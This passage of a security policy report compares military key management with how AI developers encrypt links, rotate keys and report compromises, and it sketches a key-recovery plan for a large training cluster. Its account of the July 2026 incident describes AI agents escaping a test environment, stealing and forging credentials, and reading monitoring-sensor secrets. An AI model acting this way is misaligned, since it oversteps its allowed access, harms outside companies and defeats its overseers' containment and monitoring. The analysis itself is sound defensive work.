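NVIDIA takes a similar position. Nertney and Mandakolathur say its GPUs should withstand basic physical attacks, such as recording traffic on the PCIe bus, but they exclude "sophisticated physical attacks", so guards and locked cages still matter. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that attackers can also infer encryption keys by measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and that today's AI hardware is likely to be poorly defended against this.

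Independent researchers know only partly how well the GPU's protections work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes proprietary components, undocumented functions and complex interactions between the CPU and GPU. An earlier analysis from the same line of work, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), produced security findings that the researchers reported to NVIDIA.

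### Lifetimes and defaults that aren't documented

The operator must choose most of the key lifetimes for the network protocols. IKEv2 sets no standard lifetime, and a MACsec secret entered by hand can stay in use for years if nobody changes it. Daily rotation is customary for PSP, but Linux leaves the schedule to the management software. One cluster with encrypted links could therefore have a cryptoperiod of an hour, while another has a cryptoperiod of a year.

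NVIDIA's public descriptions leave larger gaps. *Confidential Computing definitions* names a minimum and a maximum for the rotation threshold but gives no values for them and no default. The company also doesn't say how long NVLink keys last, whether the threshold applies to them, or whether one GPU in a Vera Rubin rack can get new keys while the other 71 keep working. If the whole rack has to restart, replacing one suspect key would interrupt all 72 GPUs.

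A customer with a supported machine can look up the current threshold without NVIDIA's help, because the software that sets it can also read it. To learn about NVLink keys, they would probably have to ask NVIDIA, ideally before buying the rack.

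## What frontier AI developers disclose and must report

An AI cluster's operator chooses most of its key lifetimes, so outsiders can usually learn them only if the operator publishes them. Anthropic and OpenAI have written a good deal about their security this year but very little about the keys that protect their network links. A comparison with COMSEC depends on whether developers encrypt interconnects, rotate keys, assess suspected compromises and rehearse replacing keys.

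### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) lists the results of a company-wide security effort that began in April. Anthropic's computing clusters now block outbound traffic by default. Fewer people and automated accounts have standing access to systems that contain model weights, and internal services must verify each other's identity before communicating.

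Services need keys to verify each other, and the software that does this often encrypts the connection too, but two services could verify each other and then exchange model weights without encryption. The post doesn't mention encryption or how long the keys last.

In the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic reports that it now signs all its internal token traffic. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, not login tokens.) The signatures came out of a project to check that outputs come from a particular set of weights, and they have revealed one harmless glitch. They should make tampering easier to detect, but they don't stop an eavesdropper from reading the traffic.

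Anthropic has also built prototypes of air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks, and plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. An air gap would make a stolen link key less useful, because the thief would need another way to get recordings of the traffic out. But Anthropic gave the corresponding physical controls a lower priority than other work, and someone who can reach the cables can record the traffic from them. It has since added data centre physical security to its goals due by July 2027.

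An earlier Anthropic report describes its ASL-3 protections, which are meant to keep non-government attackers from stealing model weights. They include limits on outbound bandwidth and a rule that two people must authorize certain actions, much like the Navy's two-person control of top secret key.

OpenAI has written more about replacing keys because it had to replace some. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the technical report on the incident, OpenAI moved the saved copies of the models involved to restricted storage, removed the copies left elsewhere and began rekeying the models. Rekeying doesn't protect anything copied earlier, just as it doesn't protect traffic that was already recorded.

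OpenAI's plan to prevent a repeat covers network restrictions, isolation, monitoring and incident response. It doesn't mention encrypting interconnects or practising key replacement, but one of its rules resembles COMSEC practice. When automated monitoring of a model raises a severe alert, on-call staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A similar rule for keys would have staff replace a link key unless they could show within 30 minutes that nobody had copied it.

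| Company | Encrypting interconnects | Rotating keys | Assessing suspected compromises | Rehearsing replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nothing found | Nothing found | Partly stated | Nothing found |
| OpenAI | Nothing found | Partly stated | Partly stated | Nothing found |
| Google DeepMind | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Meta | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
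| xAI | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Cloud hosts (Amazon, Google, Microsoft) | Partly stated, for traffic between data centres | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |

The two "partly stated" entries for assessment reflect investigations of particular incidents. Neither company sets out a general rule for deciding whether a key is compromised.

The first two rows cover only Anthropic's August post and roadmap and OpenAI's account of the July incident. Other documents may contain more. For example, an Anthropic risk report has a section on model-weight security, and Anthropic's transparency hub lists a separate compliance framework. "Not searched" is not evidence about a company's practice.

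### What silence shows

Finding no public disclosure of a practice is weak evidence that a company doesn't follow it. If 70% of developers rotated their link keys daily and one in five of those said so publicly, a developer that said nothing would still have a 65% chance of rotating its keys daily. Stronger evidence would be an auditor's finding or an admission like the one in NVIDIA's release notes, where the company ruled out key rotation for particular GPU configurations.

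Companies also have a reason to disclose little. Anthropic removes some details from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, and gives the full version to its full-time employees, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company.

The need for secrecy justifies hiding a system's details more than it justifies hiding its rules. The U.S. Navy publishes its cryptoperiod codes and reporting deadlines, and an enemy still can't read its messages without the keys. A developer could likewise disclose that no link key lasts more than a day and that it runs a timed emergency key replacement every quarter, without identifying any of its switches. A customer or regulator could then ask for proof that the developer does both.

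### What RAND and IAPS recommend

Outside researchers have published recommendations for securing AI systems, but these don't show what any company does. The best known are in a report on securing model weights by the research organization RAND (2024). The report draws on interviews with 32 experts and defines five security levels, from protection against amateurs at level 1 to protection against a nation-state's highest-priority operations at level 5. One of its main recommendations is confidential computing, which protects weights while a processor is using them.

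In a talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. She stressed that no company had stated its level publicly, and her estimate is now well over a year old. She co-leads a cross-industry group that wants American developers to have the option of level 5 within three years.

RAND concentrates on weights partly because they are large, often terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice. But an 800 Gb/s link carries a terabyte in ten seconds, so a thief who had recorded the traffic could recover a whole model with a single key used for half a minute. The weights' size still protects the developer if the thief has to send the recording out through the developer's network, but much less if he has tapped the fibre between two buildings.

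*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. A technique may take up only a few lines of code, so a key that exposes one second of the traffic carrying it could reveal it. The paper's main principle is compartmentalization, which limits how many people and systems hold any one secret. Small cryptonets do the same for keys. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think levels 4 and 5, which can involve shielded rooms and government-standard vetting, may be out of reach without government help.

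IAPS asks governments for a security standard specific to AI data centres, since none existed, and for public funding to protect AI chips against attacks that infer keys from a chip's emissions. It also recommends that AI companies and governments share information about incidents and near misses. Near misses are the AI equivalent of what the Navy calls "practices dangerous to security", although Navy units don't share most reports of these practices outside the unit.

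### Which secrets leaked in July 2026

The Hugging Face incident is the best public evidence of how quickly AI companies replace stolen secrets. It involved passwords, access tokens and signing keys, but OpenAI's timeline doesn't mention anyone stealing a traffic key from an interconnect.

On 10 July one of OpenAI's agents found 14 valid access tokens belonging to Hugging Face users. The tokens were in a public dataset, so anyone could have taken them. Early the next morning agents tricked a Hugging Face server into revealing production credentials and within half an hour posted them on a message board the agents shared.

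Over the weekend the agents also collected database passwords, cloud credentials, a private key for code repositories, three types of token for the company's messaging platform and dozens of keys for outside services. They used stolen signing material to forge tokens that gave access to private storage. They also stole a key for Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN) and used it about 27 hours later to enrol a machine they controlled.

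Daily expiry might have made the VPN key useless by then, but the agents still had access to the servers where they had found it and could probably have read its replacement.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days and disclosed it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the company had revoked and replaced the affected credentials, begun a wider precautionary replacement and told law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. Most of this would be familiar to a controlling authority, since the company replaced keys it only suspected were compromised and warned the other holders. The company was still working out whether the intruders had reached any customer data.

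OpenAI's test environment relied on Artifactory, a server that supplies software packages. Agents gained administrator access to it on 26 June, and OpenAI revoked the credentials they were using after a crash drew attention to the server on 4 and 5 July. On 13 July agents broke in again through a different flaw and stole the key that Artifactory used to sign login tokens.

Six days later, agents in a separate test run found that signing key among files the earlier agents had left behind. Artifactory still accepted the key, so they used it to make themselves administrators again. Like Storm-0558 in 2023, they could forge new logins with a stolen key, so they didn't need to keep a hidden foothold.

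OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. By 14:43 the agents were reading 956 secrets in a cloud storage service, including master keys for Artifactory and credentials for the monitoring tool's own sensors. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. A 24-hour reporting limit would have been of little use against an attacker that moved this quickly.

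| Secret | Exposed | Noticed | Replaced or revoked | Outsiders told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first set of Artifactory credentials | 26 June | 5 July | 5–6 July | The software's maker, about the flaw, on 6 July |
| Hugging Face's production credentials | From 11 July | Same week as the disclosure | By 16 July, with more replacements under way | The public, on 16 July |
| OpenAI's Artifactory signing key | 13 July | 19–20 July | No date given | Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July, about the wider incident |
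| OpenAI's 956 stored secrets | 19 July | 19–20 July | No date given | The public, by 26 August |

OpenAI describes rebuilding the compromised systems, but neither its account of the response nor its timeline gives a date for replacing the signing key or the 956 secrets. The rebuild may well have included new keys, but without the dates, outsiders can't tell how long the stolen key and secrets remained useful.

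OpenAI staff discovered Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July and warned Hugging Face the same day. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI (2026) published a first notice on 21 July and a technical report in late August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered the report on 26 August.

Noticing the incidents took longer than reporting them. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's research network, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. Anthropic took even longer to notice a different set of incidents, in which its models broke into outside systems during tests. The Office of Representative Casar, a member of Congress, notes in a letter to Anthropic that, by the company's own account, the earliest incident was in April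 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI's first notice and reported the incidents a week later.

### When the law requires a report

Hugging Face and OpenAI both published their accounts within days, but laws on reporting AI incidents would compel a report only in some cases. IAPS observed that most AI companies had no duty to report security incidents. It cites a significant breach at OpenAI in 2023. Like a unit that loses COMSEC material and then evaluates and closes its own case, OpenAI assessed the breach itself and didn't report it to the authorities because it judged that the attacker had acted alone, with no connection to a foreign government.

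Newer laws narrow this gap, mostly for incidents that have already caused serious harm.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does a stolen link key count on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Unauthorized access to weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases of models escaping control or deceiving their developer | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
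| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, defined much as in California after amendments | 72 hours | Probably not |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | No |
| EU code of practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, such as theft of its weights | 5 days for such a breach, and 2 to 15 days for other incidents | Possibly |
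| U.S. Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | A substantial cyber incident at a company the rule covers | 72 hours, or 24 hours after paying a ransom | Possibly |

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, who must send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under the law's clause on weights, developers must report a theft, even a proven one, only if someone is killed or injured as a result. The largest developers must also publish how they secure unreleased weights, and outsiders may eventually learn more about keys from those publications than from the incident reports.

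The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting deadlines, and Meta declined to sign.

Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but the duty to report depends on a detailed rule from CISA, which proposed one in 2024 and then postponed the final version into 2026. IAPS urged the Department of Homeland Security to make sure the forthcoming rule covers AI data centres. A large cloud company may be covered anyway because of its other business, while a smaller firm that only rents out GPUs may not be.

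### A stolen key and no proven theft

Suppose a developer finds a copy of a switch's configuration on a contractor's laptop. The file contains the long-lived MACsec secret for a link between two data centres that carried model weights last month, and nobody knows whether anyone tapped the fibre. If a Navy unit found one of its current keys exposed this way, it would have 24 hours to report it.

The developer would probably have no duty to report the incident under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU AI Act itself, because nobody has been hurt. The code of practice is the most likely of the AI rules to apply. It would require a report within five days if the developer thought a spy had probably recorded the link, but a developer that thought the contractor had just been careless could reasonably decide that there was no serious breach to report. CIRCIA also depends on the company's judgment, because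 it covers only substantial incidents and the company has to decide whether this one qualifies before anyone outside knows about it.

Ordinary privacy law may be stricter if the link also carried customers' conversations. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. California's breach law requires a company to notify people if it reasonably believes someone has both their encrypted information and the key that makes it readable. But without evidence of a tap, the developer may not believe anyone has the encrypted data.

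In this case, the developer could change the secret in minutes, privately decide that nobody had used it, and tell no one. That judgement may be right, but the Navy requires a report anyway, because someone who sees many reports might know that a second contractor had the same file.

The law also doesn't specify who must notify whom. If a cloud host owns the switches, it may discover the theft first, and the developer will learn of the theft promptly only if their contract requires the host to report it. Such contracts are rarely public.

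### Fast keys and voluntary reports

Commercial practice has arguably already overtaken the military's. The Navy changes its busiest keys daily, while a fast link that follows TLS's limit changes its keys every few seconds, with no clerk or courier who could copy them. Hugging Face replaced its affected credentials within about five days of the first theft, while the United States took 11 days to replace one GPS key in 2001. Companies can also be more open. OpenAI published a timeline accurate to the minute about six weeks after the intrusion, while the NSA's assessment of the USS Pueblo's losses stayed classified for more than four decades.

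This argument is strongest when a thief gets only one traffic key. It is weaker as a description of what frontier developers do, because the evidence concerns what the equipment can do, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said how it configures that equipment.

The opposing case is that rotation is only one part of COMSEC, because somebody still has to notice, report and assess the theft of a long-lived secret. The Artifactory signing key worked for six days after its theft because nobody at OpenAI knew it had leaked. Automatic rotation might have retired it sooner, but the agents reached the 956 secrets less than three hours after the alert.

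OpenAI also didn't have to tell any outside body about the June warnings. A Navy unit that found an intruder with administrator access to a system holding its keys would have had to tell an evaluator outside its command. OpenAI fixed the flaw it knew about, told the software's maker and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. With an outside evaluator, the decision to resume wouldn't have rested only with people who wanted the tests to continue. The evaluator might still have let them resume, and the Navy's evaluators failed to catch John Walker for 17 years.

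OpenAI had the security firm CrowdStrike check its main findings, and had two AI safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, review how the models had behaved. These reviews were useful, but OpenAI commissioned them after the damage was public, and they can't replace an evaluator who receives every report, including those about keys that turn out to be safe.

The second case is more convincing, because the secrets involved in the July damage were mostly long-lived credentials, and changing traffic keys more often wouldn't have protected them. Developers may well be ahead of the armed services in routine key changes, but they are behind on reporting and independent judgement, or at least haven't shown otherwise.

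Anthropic has committed to giving embedded independent evaluators deeper access to its models and internal information, and plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support such work. If those evaluators also received reports of lost keys, a developer could get an outside judgement on each report without revealing to attackers which keys had leaked.

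## A key-compromise recovery plan for an encrypted AI cluster

A developer that loses a key will recover faster if it already has a plan. In their draft for NIST, Barker and Barker call a compromise-recovery plan essential and list what it should cover. Most of the list suits an AI cluster, though they didn't write it for one.

Suppose a developer is training a model on the cluster described below. The cluster's features are all assumptions, and those without a named source are invented.

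- The cluster has 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, spread over four buildings. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe training at about this scale at Meta.
- The GPUs form 20 groups called replicas. As in Meta's design, each replica holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data, and the replicas combine their results after every step.
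- MACsec encrypts the 800 Gb/s links between buildings. Each link has its own long-lived secret and gets a new traffic key every hour.
- One key server creates the link secrets and sends them to the switches under a single key-encryption key.
- A key broker gives servers the key to the stored weights only after they pass attestation. This assumes that GPUs can attest and still train efficiently across many servers, which NVIDIA's confidential modes didn't support well in 2025.
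- A checkpoint, the saved copy from which training can resume, takes up one terabyte. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) measured about 1.3 terabytes on a 504-GPU cluster.

### What goes into the plan

The plan names a key officer, who is always on call and has the powers of a military controlling authority, including the power to pause training. It also names the people who replace keys and says what a warning must contain, such as which key is suspect and which links it affects. Barker and Barker make anyone who suspects a compromise responsible for reporting it, so every engineer needs the officer's number. They also want the plan to be easily accessible, so the developer should keep a copy outside the cluster, because staff may have to shut down the network that holds the original.

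Barker and Barker require an inventory of all long-term keys. It records each key's owner, use and expiry date, but normally not the secret itself. The developer has an identity key in every GPU and server, so its inventory starts at 112,500 entries and software has to maintain it. The hourly traffic keys don't need entries.

The plan also needs two routes for delivering new keys. Barker and Barker prefer an automated route because it restores service quickly, but the developer needs a manual one in case a thief controls the key server.

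Members of a military cryptonet promptly destroy a compromised traffic key, but the developer may need a stolen storage key to open its own checkpoints. Barker and Barker forbid using a compromised key to protect anything new, but allow people who know the risks to decrypt existing data with it. Staff should therefore re-encrypt the checkpoints under a new key before they erase the old one, or they could lose the model.

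### One link's traffic key

A switch crashes, and an engineer e-mails a copy of its memory to the manufacturer. Ten minutes later, a scan of outgoing mail finds a link's current traffic key in the file. The software immediately alerts the key officer and adds the case to a daily list for an outside evaluator. The developer presumes the key is compromised because it has left the company's control, even though the manufacturer is probably harmless.

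Before replacing anything, staff check whether the file also contains the link's long-lived secret. If it does, they replace that secret first, using a route that the old secret doesn't protect. If it doesn't, the switches only need to generate a new traffic key, which takes seconds and doesn't interrupt training. Staff then work out what crossed the link while the old key was in use.

They test the change by sending a harmless frame encrypted under the old key. The receiving switch must reject the frame once the brief overlap between keys has ended.

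### The key server

The key server's log shows that an administrator's account exported the key-encryption key at 3 a.m., while the administrator was on holiday. Whoever notices has 15 minutes to tell the key officer, who has an hour to warn the people running the switches and 24 hours to tell the outside evaluator. These deadlines are also assumptions. The warnings go by a channel that doesn't rely on the key server. Barker and Barker advise telling only those affected at this stage, so that nobody else is tempted to exploit the theft. The developer can tell the public once it has replaced the keys.

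If a key-encryption key is stolen, the developer must presume a much broader compromise than for a traffic key, because the stolen key also exposes the link secrets and the hourly traffic keys. The developer must treat all traffic between buildings as exposed, back to the day the key-encryption key came into use.

Staff replace the keys in this order:

1. They disconnect the key server and stop checkpoints from crossing between buildings.
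2. They build a new server from clean software, with new administrator credentials.
3. They deliver a new key-encryption key to the switches by hand.
4. The new server sends new link secrets, starting with the links that carry checkpoints, and each link generates a new traffic key.
5. They delete the old secrets from every switch and check the result against the inventory.

An engineer can test the recovery by trying to decrypt traffic recorded after the key change, using everything the thief could have had. If the engineer succeeds, the cluster hasn't recovered. Counting the replaced keys isn't a sufficient test, because a new key may have been sent encrypted under an old one.

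### A device identity or an attestation root

The third case is worse because the cluster relies on attestation to decide which machines receive keys. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a broker that compares each machine's measurements with expected values before releasing a key that only that machine can use. The system also rejects replayed reports, but an impostor with a genuine signing key can pass all these checks.

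The damage depends on which key leaked. AMD's root key signs a key for each processor family, and the family key signs certificates for individual chips. An attacker with one chip's key can impersonate that chip, but with the family key could sign certificates for any number of fake chips.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's confidential virtual machines, describes how researchers used software alone to extract the seed of the attestation keys from AMD's Milan processors. They could then forge reports for any firmware version on the affected chips, so requiring newer firmware would not have shut out someone with a stolen seed. A patch closed the route they first used. Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's GPUs also derive their attestation keys from a fused secret and firmware measurements. A thief who had the fused secret could therefore probably do the same.

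In the hypothetical cluster, the broker's log shows key requests from two places under the same GPU identity. The key officer learns of this within 15 minutes and notifies the chipmaker and any cloud host the same day, and the evaluator within 24 hours. The developer presumes any machine presenting an affected identity is an impostor until someone has found it in a rack.

The broker first stops releasing keys to the affected hardware. Jobs already running can probably continue. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), falsely issued attestations could let a fake machine join a network, perhaps undetected, without necessarily exposing the machines already there. Staff then try to match every open session to a physical server and close any they can't match. After installing any fix from the chipmaker, they replace the storage keys and other credentials that a fake machine may have received,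 and re-encrypt the weights. They readmit the servers in batches only after finishing these steps.

If all 12,500 servers need a visit and each visit takes ten minutes, 20 technicians need about 13 eight-hour days.

Staff test the result by sending the broker a report signed with a retired key, which the broker must reject. If the fused secret has leaked and the chipmaker has no fix, the developer can't fully restore trust in that chip. The developer can then retire the hardware or rely on serial-number lists and locked cages.

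### What a pause costs

Replacing the key server's secrets may require a pause in training. If the key officer stops all 100,000 GPUs for 30 minutes, the developer loses 50,000 GPU-hours. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median on-demand price of $3.92 an hour for NVIDIA's H100 in November 2026, so the pause would cost $196,000. It would cost $141,000 at the $2.82 on SemiAnalysis's spot index in March, and about $400,000 at Sarı's median for the newer B200. A developer with a negotiated contract may well pay less than the listed prices.

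Restarting training also takes up to 10 minutes at this scale, according to Salpekar and colleagues. Staff lose almost no work if they first save a checkpoint, which Lablup estimated took 18 to 32 seconds on its much smaller cluster.

If operators stop training immediately, they have to repeat all the work since the last checkpoint, which averages half a checkpoint interval. *Checkmate* (2025) gives an example in which one failure on 16,000 GPUs, with checkpoints every 30 minutes, means repeating 4,096 GPU-hours of work.

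The table's assumptions are a 30-minute pause, a 10-minute restart and, in the first row, 30 seconds to save. The 33-minute interval comes from Meta and the longer ones from Lablup.

| How training stops | Cluster time lost | Cost at $3.92 an hour | Worth it at a 10% chance of theft if the next key change is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| After saving a checkpoint | 41 minutes | $265,000 | 7 hours away |
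| At once, checkpoints every 33 minutes | 57 minutes | $370,000 | 9 hours away |
| At once, every 82 minutes | 81 minutes | $528,000 | 13 hours away |
| At once, every 2 hours 14 minutes | 107 minutes | $697,000 | 18 hours away |
| At once, every 3 hours 19 minutes | 140 minutes | $911,000 | 23 hours away |

The last column compares the pause with letting the suspect key run until its next change. It assumes that the thief already has one copy of the model and would capture a newer one just before the key changes. The thief would then gain roughly the training done between the two copies, which costs the developer as much per hour as a pause does. The hourly cost therefore cancels out, and pausing is worthwhile if the chance of theft times the time left on the key exceeds the cluster time lost.

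Under this rule, a traffic key that changes every hour rarely justifies a pause, because the chance of theft would have to be above about two-thirds even if the key had just come into use. For a key-encryption key with 60 days left, even a 1% chance of theft justifies a pause, since 1% of 60 days is over 14 hours.

Much more is at stake if the thief doesn't have a copy yet. The first checkpoint he captures thirty days into training contains thirty days of work, so a 41-minute pause is worthwhile if the chance of theft is above about one in a thousand. The harm someone could do with the model would lower that threshold further, but the threshold rises if the thief probably can't record the link.

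Saving a checkpoint before the pause is cheaper, but it could send the whole model over a link the thief is recording. If staff can't save the checkpoint within one building, they should stop at once, which costs about $106,000 more at Meta's checkpoint interval. They should also finish replacing the keys before restarting, because a restart loads the model across the network again.

More frequent checkpoints reduce the amount of training lost in an immediate stop. A standard formula for the best interval is √(2δM), where δ is the time to save a checkpoint and M is the average time between failures. Using its own figures of 18 seconds and 56 hours, Lablup calculated an interval of 45 minutes, about a third of the one it used for most of the training. But each extra checkpoint puts another copy of the model on the network.

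The developer could instead stop one replica at a time while the others keep training. In Meta's design, each recovery stalls the whole cluster for about three minutes, so 20 recoveries would add an hour of stalls to the 30 minutes' worth of computing lost from the stopped replicas. Planned stops might cause shorter stalls than failures do, but the old secrets would stay in use for longer. For an urgent replacement, stopping all the replicas at once looks better.

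### Weights that have already leaked

An 800 Gb/s link could carry the one-terabyte checkpoint in ten seconds, or 90 times in the 15 minutes staff are given to notify the key officer. New keys protect later traffic and model versions, but they can't recover weights that the thief has already captured.

New keys protect more if the theft happens early in training. A thief who captures a checkpoint in the first week has a poor model, and new keys protect most of what the developer will eventually build. After a theft in the last week, they protect little, and the developer may have to assume that somebody else can run its model without any of its safeguards.

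A tap doesn't always capture a whole checkpoint. In Lablup's cluster, each server saved only about 20 gigabytes of a checkpoint on average, so a tap on one server's storage link would have captured less than 2% of it. A tap on a link between buildings could capture more, because that link may combine the traffic of thousands of servers.

Besides checkpoints, copies of the model travel between replicas. In Meta's design, a replica recovering from a failure fetches the model's current state from healthy replicas, which may be in other buildings. Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes at this scale, or about 80 a day. The recovery transfers don't use the GPUs' high-speed network, so a developer that encrypted only that network would leave these transfers exposed.

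### Would forward secrecy make the routine unnecessary?

If the two ends of each link ran a fresh Diffie–Hellman exchange every minute and erased the old keys, a stolen traffic key would expose one minute of traffic, and a stolen identity key wouldn't decrypt any recorded traffic. The developer would have no reserve keys to count, and a lost traffic key would expire before anyone could finish an incident report. A reader could fairly ask why such a cluster would need officers, deadlines and evaluators.

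This objection is mostly right for traffic keys. Software can replace them and log any loss, and a person needs to review a loss only if a checkpoint crossed the link during that minute. A minute is long enough to send six checkpoints.

The objection is much weaker for the keys that control who may take part in the exchange. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a Blackwell GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates. The session keys are therefore no more trustworthy than that attestation, however short-lived they are. Extracting an attestation key, as academic teams did in 2025, "completely invalidates attestation guarantees", according to *πCreds* (2026).

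The key broker and the servers remain targets. An intruder who controls a server can read the weights before the network card encrypts them, without stealing a key. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents likewise targeted stored secrets rather than link traffic.

Forward secrecy makes it easier to catch someone who steals an identity key. The thief can't record the link and decrypt it later with the stolen key, so he has to impersonate a machine while the real one may be running. This can leave traces, such as a duplicate serial number. Those traces help only if somebody reads the logs, reports what they find and has the authority to act.

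A sensible middle course is to let software handle lost traffic keys and reserve the full reporting routine for any key that can obtain or authorize other keys. The evaluator would then have fewer, more serious reports to read.

### How an outsider could judge readiness

Customers, regulators and insurers can't inspect every switch, but they could ask a developer for a few figures that don't reveal how its network is built.

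| Measure | What to ask for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to replace every key | When the last machine switched, in a live test | An average hides the slowest machines |
| Share of long-term keys inventoried | A check that starts from the machines | A check that starts from the inventory can't find keys that nobody recorded |
| Date of the last drill | Which keys staff replaced, and whether the keys were real | A discussion around a table may count as a drill |
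| Time from suspicion to report | The median and longest times in the past year | A company that reports nothing has no slow reports |

The plan should measure key replacement time until the last server has switched, because even a few servers can keep the old key in use. If 99.9% of the cluster's servers accept a new key, 12 or 13 still have the old one.

An auditor can estimate the inventory's coverage from a small sample. Suppose the auditor picks 59 long-term keys at random from the machines themselves and finds all of them in the inventory. If the inventory covered only 95% of the keys, the chance of that result would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the inventory covers at least 95% of the keys.

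The sample is less informative if the developer has time to prepare for it. U.S. Army auditors normally give about 45 days' notice, but they can arrive unannounced when they have security concerns. An AI developer's auditors would need the same right.

Reporting times are harder to check, because the developer's records may show when someone filed a report but not when they first became suspicious. An auditor could measure the delay by leaving a marked dummy key where staff should notice it, such as in a shared folder, and timing how long a report takes to reach the key officer. If nobody reports the key within a month, fast reporting times from real incidents are weak evidence that staff report compromises promptly.
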